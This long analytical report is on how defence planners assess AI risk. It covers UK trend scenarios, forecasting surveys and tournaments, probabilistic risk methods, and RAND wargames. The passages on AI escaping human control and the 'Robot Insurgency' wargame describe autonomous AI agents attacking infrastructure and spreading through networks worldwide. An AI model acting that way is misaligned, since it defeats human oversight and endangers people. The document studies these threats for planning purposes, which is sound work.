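The only estimate on the scale of a global catastrophe in the chapter on technology is that drug-resistant infections could kill 10 million people a year by the middle of the century if governments do not act. The section on AI has no comparable figure. This difference mostly reflects the available evidence, so it does not show that drug resistance is the larger danger. Doctors can project future deaths from the resistant infections they see today, but there are no deaths from an AI catastrophe on which to base a similar projection.

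### Five scenarios without an AI shock

For the sixth edition, in 2018, the Ministry of Defence described four possible worlds, which differ in whether states hold most of the power or share it with companies, cities and other groups, and in whether these actors mainly cooperate or compete. In the seventh edition, the ministry added five "pathways", stories of how today's world might turn into a different one, each with a set of *watchpoints*, events that would suggest the world was moving that way.

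| Scenario | How it comes about | One watchpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threats drive a new multilateral accommodation | Climate disruption, a deadly pandemic, weapons proliferation and failures in space push states to cooperate | A global agreement on regulating technology |
| The current system endures in a multipolar world | A resurgent United States and its partners preserve existing institutions | New states join NATO |
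| Changing spheres of influence | China builds a Eurasian bloc while Western democracies struggle | China leads in setting technology standards |
| Competition and decoupling lead to conflict and a deglobalised world | Rivalry over trade, resources and influence ends in a devastating regional war | Arms control talks fail |
| Incremental instability leads to a new networked order | Small crises overwhelm governments, and companies, cities and criminal groups fill the gap | Companies take the lead in regulating technology |

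The ministry's summaries of these scenarios do not mention AI. They present technology mostly as something for governments or companies to regulate. Even the first scenario, in which existential threats bring states together, does not list AI among the threats.

The two questions behind the scenarios, both about how people and institutions share power, help to explain this. An AI system that escaped human control would not fit easily into any of the four worlds, because it is neither a state nor one of the other groups. A false missile warning would be just as hard to place, since it could happen in a cooperative world or a competitive one. Using the speed of AI progress as one of the two questions would have produced very different scenarios.

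The omission is reasonable in scenarios about world order, and planners can make up for it themselves. They could run each of the five scenarios twice, once with slow AI progress and once with one country suddenly taking the lead. In the fourth scenario, a sudden lead could give a rival a reason to attack before it fell further behind. In the first, fear of AI might help make governments cooperate. But a ministry that tested its plans only against the published versions could pass all five tests without considering that an AI system might fail.

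### Scenarios built around AI

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues examines how researchers forecast the arrival of AGI and how planners should use the forecasts. It sorts expert opinion into three positions rather than averaging the dates, and each position could be the basis of a scenario.

"Scaling maximalists" think that present methods, with much more computing power and AI systems helping with the research, will produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The most detailed version of this view is *AI 2027*, a story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research. "Paradigm shift advocates" think developers still need important new ideas. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept that the technology will arrive early, but they expect laws, habits and the need for new equipment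 to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later.

These groups disagree about whether present methods are enough to produce AGI, how quickly organisations will adopt it once it exists, and how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level. AI could improve rapidly inside a laboratory while the rest of the economy changed slowly. A defence ministry that watched employment and productivity would then see almost nothing unusual until the developer released its system or a foreign government seized it.

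Sarma and colleagues advise officials to pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to cope with. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also argue that preparing for an inconvenient scenario often produces tools that work in easier ones. This is true of some measures, such as training staff to assess AI systems, but less so of expensive equipment, which may be useless if the scenario never happens.

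*AI 2027* also shows how easily people can mistake a scenario for a forecast. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030, and a planner who had treated the scenario as a prediction might then have discarded it. Even with the later date, a ministry that had used it to ask who would protect an AI laboratory from foreign spies would still need an answer.

### Gaps in the methods

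AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the forecasts about it. Forecasters who do well on short-range questions with clear answers may not do well on a long-range question about an unprecedented event.

The measurements are also unreliable. Developers track progress with *benchmarks*, standard sets of test questions, but Sarma and colleagues found that leading ones often become too easy within two years of release. Test questions also end up in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. In one case, OpenAI had paid for a mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the questions learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its results.

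The influential models of AI progress come from a few people. Other researchers have criticised the models' assumptions but have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code. According to the review, a field with such high stakes should have this kind of scrutiny. Several forecasts that seem to agree may rest on the same few assumptions, so bringing in economists and historians of technology could help.

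Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target that the whole industry planned around. Defence reports could have a similar effect. If several ministries predict an intense race for military AI, each has a reason to spend more, which makes the race more likely.

The RAND review assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, perhaps at varying rates. It mentions that a long slump is possible but does not develop a scenario for one. A defence ministry would need that scenario too, because it could cut crews and conventional equipment in anticipation of AI systems that then fail to appear.

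Language models also wrote most of the first draft. The human researchers chose the direction and revised the text. They checked every reference after finding that the models had sometimes cited papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that different models might share blind spots. The review does not claim to be a systematic survey of the literature, and it is better evidence of the range of arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

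Another weakness of government trend reports is the long gap between editions. Sarma and colleagues cite a measure from the testing organisation METR, which estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete half the time. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would grow about 1,250-fold in six years, the gap between the sixth and seventh editions of *Global Strategic Trends*. Even the annual *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year.

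### How the 2003 predictions turned out

Most of the period the first edition covers has now passed. The table compares some of the Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre's expectations with what actually happened.

| Expectation in 2003 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failing states would threaten global security more than resurgent ones | Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | Wrong by 2022 |
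| NATO would "inevitably" become more political and less military | It rebuilt its defences against Russia | Wrong |
| Russia's population would probably fall by 8–10% by 2015 | It hardly changed | Wrong |
| Alternative energy had little prospect of revolutionary breakthroughs | Solar farms became the cheapest source of new electricity in most countries | Misleading |
| Fossil fuels would remain dominant | They still supply most of the world's energy | Right so far |
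| China might be the second-largest military spender by 2030 | It already is | Right |
| AI might allow weapons to make tactical decisions alone by 2030 | Some weapons can already select and attack targets | Right, but vague |

These seven examples come from a document with 116 numbered implications for British defence, so they cannot show its overall success rate. A fair test would grade all 116, and the graders would first have to agree on what many of them meant.

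The claim about failing states was sensible when the centre made it. Al-Qaeda had planned the 2001 attacks from Afghanistan, and civil wars in Syria and Libya later created serious dangers for other countries. But the centre also wrote that Russia's collapse would be a greater risk to the West than its resurgence. It expected Russia to focus on domestic affairs until at least 2015, probably, but two of the invasions in the table happened before then.

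The Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre did consider a Russian resurgence in the report. It said that a major conventional threat to Europe would probably arise only if Russia recovered its economy, military capability and hostile intent towards 2030, and it included a renewed threat to Europe, "perhaps from a resurgent Russia", in its list of shocks. The analysts identified the right danger but gave it too little weight. Adding an AI catastrophe to a list of possible shocks would therefore achieve little if the main plan still assumed that it would not happen.

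The mistake about energy was different. The centre's shock list included a sudden breakthrough such as fusion power, but a long series of improvements to an existing technology, solar panels, changed the market instead. Analysts who look only for dramatic inventions can miss this kind of change. AI has developed in a similar way in one respect. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, a rate that produces an enormous total increase even if no single year looks like a breakthrough.

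Some predictions came with conditions that make them almost impossible to grade. The centre judged that North Korea, Iran and Iraq would develop nuclear weapons before 2015 unless outsiders intervened. North Korea tested one in 2006. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq the month the report came out, and inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme. Because of the invasion, the prediction about Iraq was never strictly tested, although the evidence behind it was plainly wrong.

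The list of 44 shocks looks more impressive, though a list that long should contain some successes. It includes a new disease that quickly kills millions, a collapse of the financial system, an American withdrawal from cooperation with international bodies, and Britain reasserting its own law over European courts. Events since then resemble all four, some more closely than others. If each of the 44 shocks had only a 5% chance of happening, about two would happen on average. If they were also independent, there would be about a 90% chance of at least one.

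Later editions have had similar trouble. According to the seventh edition, when the sixth appeared in 2018, many people thought the world economy was too interconnected for states to risk war. Within five years there had been a pandemic and a full-scale war in Europe.

### Testing plans instead of predicting

The usual reply to this record is that trend reports were never meant to predict. The Joint Doctrine and Concepts Centre quoted a British government unit that described futures work as "rehearsing possibilities", so that an organisation can respond better if one of them happens. The Centre included shocks partly to stop its own staff from trusting trends too much. The Ministry of Defence presents the seventh edition as a way to test assumptions, because planners otherwise tend to assume a future that fits what they already believe.

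This is a good defence of scenarios but not of trends. The ministry says it is impossible to predict the future, yet all 22 of its trends contain the word "will". If each had a 90% chance of proving correct and they were independent, the chance that all 22 would hold would be only about 10%. Many of them are linked, which changes the figure, but a planner who relies on the whole set is still relying on predictions.

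Scenarios meant to test plans can at least be judged by whether they change any. According to the Ministry of Defence, each edition of its trends report has informed documents such as the National Security Strategy. That is weak evidence of value, because officials can cite a report in a strategy and still make the choices they already preferred. Better evidence would be a record of the plan before the scenarios were used, the weaknesses they exposed and the changes that followed.

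Suppose a ministry plans to let AI run its supply depots and to dismiss the staff who could run them by hand. In a scenario where the software fails for ten days, units run short of ammunition on the fourth day, so the ministry keeps some of the staff. It can test this decision before a real failure by switching the software off during an exercise and seeing how long the depots keep working.

A stricter test would split a group of planners into two equal teams, one working with scenarios and the other spending the same time on ordinary briefings. Both teams would then plan a response to a surprise that neither had studied, and judges who did not know which team had used scenarios would grade the plans. The result would apply more to exercises than to real wars, but it would be stronger evidence than the planners' opinion that the scenarios were useful.

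Watchpoints provide another check, if they are specific enough. The Ministry of Defence's watchpoints have no dates, and many have no clear threshold. Some would be of little use to planners even if they happened. For example, "New member states are admitted to NATO" is listed as a sign of the second scenario. But Sweden had joined in March 2024, shortly before the edition appeared, during a war that could equally have led to the fourth scenario.

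A good watchpoint for one scenario is unlikely to appear in the other four. Suppose exactly one of the five scenarios will come true and all are equally likely. If a watchpoint has a 60% chance of appearing in one scenario and a 50% chance in each of the others, seeing it raises that scenario's probability only from 20% to 23%. If the chance in each of the others is 10%, seeing it raises the probability to 60%.

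None of the watchpoints in the ministry's summary measures what AI can do. Sarma and colleagues suggest two that would: AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either could happen in any of the ministry's five worlds, so it would not help planners tell those worlds apart, but it would mean that all five needed rewriting.

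## What expert surveys and forecasts say, and how accurate they have been

The American and British risk assessments and the Ministry of Defence's trend reports give no probability for an AI catastrophe. Some researchers have tried to estimate one with a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Others run forecasting tournaments and panels, where they ask participants for the probability of defined events and score the answers later.

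Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next few years range from under 0.1% to more than 20%, largely because people mean very different things by "catastrophe". The forecasters have a track record only on AI progress, since no AI catastrophe has happened.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm AI would do between 2025 and 2030. They recruited through direct invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public sign-up form. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk. Nearly half worked at universities, 12 worked for governments and nine worked for leading AI companies.

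The study covered 24 risks, from biased decisions and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 on environmental harm to 163 on the difficulty of explaining AI decisions.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Someone who gave 15 points to the top level, "catastrophic", was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new precautions against AI risks, and once for a world in which governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw one another's ratings and anonymous reasons and could change their answers. In total, 214 experts took part in all three rounds.

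Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Average chance of catastrophe, 2025–30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
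| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order of these five means little, because their severity scores differ by only 0.05. The categories also overlap, since AI that helped someone design a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. With practical precautions, the chance of catastrophe fell to about 12% for each of those two risks, but it stayed above 5% for all 24 risks.

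Planners cannot add these figures together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The combined chance might be little higher than the largest single figure, about 21%, if the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against calculating it from the separate figures.

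The averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 2% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the mean is about 11%, although nine of the ten think catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

The usual threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The Delphi study used a death threshold ten times lower (more than 1 million) and a financial threshold 100 times lower (more than $100 billion in losses). It also counted comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage, so an AI failure that cost as much would qualify even without setting back civilisation.

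The losses may not have to come from a single event. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" over the five years. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year.

An expert who predicted a "catastrophe" could have been adding up years of AI-assisted fraud, which no defence ministry would call a shock. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI plays a part in only some of these crimes.

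A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could change the results. For illustration, suppose that the 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks referred only to deaths, and that disasters ten times larger are ten times less likely. The chance of more than 10 million deaths would then be about 2%, and of more than 800 million about 0.03%. If disasters ten times larger were only three times less likely, those figures would be 7% and 0.9%. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, gave chances of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The different thresholds alone could account for most of the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

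### The armed forces as a vulnerable sector

The Delphi panel also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, and placed national security among the three most vulnerable, along with information and finance. The experts agreed most strongly about national security's exposure to dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes one expert who said that armed forces are targets for AI-enabled attacks and that their own AI failures could set off wider international crises.

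The study defined national security as the armed forces, so this finding bears directly on defence planning. It supports spending on protecting military networks, for example, but it does not show which systems would fail or how a failure would affect a war. A high vulnerability rating also doesn't mean that an attack is likely. Few of the experts worked in government, so most were probably judging military systems from the outside.

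### What experts think governments can do

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used the same method at RAND to look for measures that would give developers a reason to make an AI catastrophe less likely. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds.

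The panel considered the value and feasibility of most of the measures uncertain, and by the last round it had become more doubtful that most of them were feasible. It preferred voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. It found mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular groups the least promising. The panel thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

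Saeri and colleagues' panel, by contrast, said that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI should have the main responsibility for reducing the risks. The panels do not necessarily disagree, because people can believe that a government should act and still expect that it won't.

The RAND results are partly a forecast about American politics, which can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order was narrower than the comprehensive action the panel had doubted, but much more forceful than a voluntary standard. The panel's views from early 2025 are poor evidence of what the government would do after a serious AI accident.

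### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to combine expert knowledge with forecasting skill was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. Most superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

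The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other participants' forecasts. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers, but *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary by Astral Codex Ten, notes that this did not happen. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

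After months of argument, the groups' forecasts still differed by a factor of eight. The first results from the tournament now let planners compare the groups' track records, which might help them decide which group to trust.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

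Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Their errors also varied in direction, since both groups expected more progress than occurred in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who took part in a later panel, found the same pattern when he compared newer forecasts with 18 months of results (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and AI company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

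| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI could complete 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in a 2024 survey: about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

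Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. He thinks he still expected too little progress, partly because he did not know in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he assumed a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores, since a rise from 2% to 4% may be comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20% rather than from 10% to 12%.

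The expert panel that Todd joined made the same mistake. It gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which implies about a 6% chance in any one year if the chance is the same every year. But little more than a year after the panel began, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems.

Todd's review is informal, and many of the questions he chose concern mathematics, software and revenue, where AI has advanced especially quickly. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. Some expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Even so, if a defence ministry had taken the typical expert forecast of early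 2025 as its worst case, AI progress would have exceeded it within months.

### What newer panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) shows that both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

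In May and June 2026, the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The panellists most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

This event requires only 50 deaths, a much lower threshold than the Delphi study's catastrophe, yet the panel thought it less likely in the near term. Panellists saw a one-in-four chance that the event, if it ever happened, would come by 2031. This implies an overall chance by that year of roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone. Several differences could explain their higher estimate. The Delphi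 study also counted harms such as the loss of democracy, may have included losses that built up over several years, and reported means instead of medians. Its experts may also have been more worried.

The institute's panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert forecasts for two scenarios. AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 if progress is slow, but matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work if progress is rapid.

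| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI. Some panellists argued that AI would be involved in almost every route to disaster, a view similar to Willis and colleagues' description of AI as a risk amplifier. Others thought nuclear war and other older dangers would remain large risks even without AI.

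The Economist Intelligence Unit classes only two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Six of those eight are NATO members, so a defence ministry in the alliance could lose bases, intelligence or suppliers that its plans depend on.

Forecasts about war itself are less common. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters considered AI in nuclear command and measures to build confidence between nuclear powers. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* draws on a survey of nearly 450 strategists and foresight practitioners. The futures they described include a war over Taiwan, more countries with nuclear weapons, and AI that equals or surpasses human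 abilities within ten years. A ministry would still need to work out how these events might affect one another.

### From forecasting progress to forecasting catastrophe

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. They may also have underestimated the danger, but their record on progress isn't enough to show that. For a catastrophe to happen, AI has to become capable enough, somebody has to use it dangerously or lose control of it, and the safeguards have to fail. Faster progress gives governments less time to prepare, but it doesn't determine how they respond.

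If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, then on the institute's figures someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.6%. Tripling the chance of rapid progress to 60% would raise the risk to 6.8%, which is slightly less than double.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The experts' better record on AI progress is therefore a reason to trust them more on AI progress, but it does not show that their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction is more accurate than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

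Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Because the Olympiad result did happen, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

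One bad score does not prove that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 1% chance should happen about once in every 100 cases. If 1% is the correct probability, a forecaster who always says 1% will have an average score of about 0.01 over many questions, compared with about 0.09 for one who always says 30%. Dozens of questions are available on AI progress, and forecasters can learn from their mistakes within a year or two.

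Nearly every score for a catastrophe forecast comes from a year in which no catastrophe happened. In such a year, a yearly forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, although the second forecast is ten times higher than the first.

Even a long record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about which risk estimate is right. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that a century will pass without a catastrophe. At 1%, the chance is still 37%. If a planner initially thought these two levels of risk equally likely, a century without a catastrophe would raise the probability of the lower one only to 71%. Raising it to 95% would take about 325 years. Four years would raise it to just 51%, so the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Forecasts of human extinction also can't be checked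 against the event itself, because no one would survive it.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who spend their careers on AI risk may do so because they already think it is serious, and the most worried may be the most willing to complete a long survey. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, and only 163 of those people took part. If those 163 gave a risk a 20% chance on average and the other 663 would have said 5%, the average for all 826 would have been about 8%.

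Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also that 79% of their experts came from Europe or North America. They chose specialists because most general forecasters could not tell 24 technical risks apart. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress partly supports that choice. But experts on AI are not necessarily experts on how armies, banks or voters react to a disaster, which may matter just as much to the death toll.

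Unclear questions cause a different kind of error. The first version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported a 23% probability of rapid AI progress. But the survey had asked its expert panel to predict what share of the panel would later say that progress had been rapid, and 23% was the average answer. This is different from the probability of rapid progress, because someone could be certain both that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that the majority will be right to disagree. A reader pointed out the mistake in a discussion of the report, and the institute corrected it.

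More precise wording has drawbacks too. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order of June 2026 did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The wording makes the forecast easy to score, but a planner who wants to know whether governments will intervene would hardly care whether they did so before or after release. The 2022 tournament dealt with the vague idea of AGI by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed by 2030. The answer will be clear, but it will depend on one man's opinion.

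Averaging forecasts usually makes them more accurate. In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and nearly everyone erred in the same direction on AI progress. Forecasters read the same research and see the same test results. Official and semi-official documents then reuse their forecasts. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024), for instance, took its dates for advanced AI from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. A ministry that found the same date in both sources would still have only one estimate.

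In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, an online debate about the value of such work, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive answered that forecasts at least make beliefs specific and hold people to them. He also said that experts and superforecasters largely agree about biological and cyber risks from AI, although they disagree about the risk of extinction. The institute has advised senior American national security officials, but it cannot publish many of the details, so outsiders can't judge whether the advice improved decisions.

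### Putting numbers on imagined disasters

A ministry needs scenarios to decide what to prepare for and probabilities to decide how much to spend. Foretell, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early attempt to combine the two. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, the project's researchers wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and technological rivalry between the United States and China, and linked them to forecasts from a crowd. Planners could then see which scenario the world seemed to be approaching.

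*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious method based on insurance. It is modelled on a real exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented terrorist attack. In the 2024 version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta, and the insurers receive details down to the wind direction. Although no such attack has happened, insurers can use these details to look up which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

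Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate team of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would then repeat. Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each round should move some disasters out of the last group. Keeping the teams separate also helps because people who have spent weeks writing a story may come to find it too believable.

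In the simplest insurance model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the random number of events up to time *t*, and each *Z* is the loss from one event. The average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

Suppose AI accidents have happened twice a year and cost $1 billion each, for an average loss of $2 billion a year. Writers then describe a failure that would cost $1 trillion, and underwriters give it a 1 in 500 chance each year. That adds $2 billion to the expected annual loss, doubling it. There would be a 90% chance of seeing no such failure in 50 years, so an insurer that relied only on past losses would probably have missed half of the risk.

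The figure of 1 in 500 is the weak point. In the American exercise, insurers are given an attack and estimate only its cost, which is easier than estimating its likelihood. Detail can mislead them about likelihood, because each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as described. Underwriters would therefore have to price a range of similar disasters. The simple model also assumes that the number of events and their cost are unrelated, but more capable AI could increase both.

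Engineers also have few past disasters to draw on when they assess nuclear power stations. They use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks an accident into steps, such as a failed pump followed by a failed backup, and estimates the chance of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a workbook for AI developers and regulators. Assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They estimate the likelihood and severity of each route, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

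AI systems are harder to divide into parts than power stations are. A power station's pump has a known failure rate, but nobody can look up the failure rate of one piece of a language model, and the system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask for broad probability bands, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of exact figures.

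The uncertainty grows quickly with the number of steps. If a disaster requires three steps and each has a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. That range is too wide to rank AI against a pandemic, which supports Willis and colleagues' decision not to centre their comparison on probabilities. The calculation can still help a ministry choose between precautions. If a manual check makes one of the steps ten times less likely, the whole disaster becomes ten times less likely, wherever in the range the true figure lies.

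## What wargames and simulated crises show

Defence ministries use *wargames* to study how officials would behave in a crisis and what they would lack, which forecast probabilities do not show. In these exercises, people or AI models play the parties to a crisis and make decisions that affect what happens next. Some games train the players, and others help to answer a research question. An essay in War on the Rocks treats this distinction as fundamental.

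Researchers have built three kinds of game about AI. In some, people play through a crisis that AI has caused. In others, AI models play the states, with no people involved. In the rest, people play through a military crisis with advice from AI. Planners should interpret the results of each kind separately, because how officials respond to an AI accident doesn't show how a language model would handle a nuclear crisis.

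### People playing an AI emergency

RAND runs short exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI. Girven, who works on them, reported 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

A session lasts two hours, and its 10 to 16 players need no preparation. Some groups play members of the US National Security Council. An expert briefs them, and they discuss and recommend a course of action. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Observers note what the players argued about and what they wished the government had.

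Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four sessions of the same scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators find that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories.

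The players' advice depended above all on who they thought had attacked. The last column of the table is an inference from the scenario.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Danger if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | The United States confronts a country whose help it needs |
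| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China | The coalition may include the attacker |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Work quickly with China to lock down networks | The United States reveals its weaknesses to its attacker |

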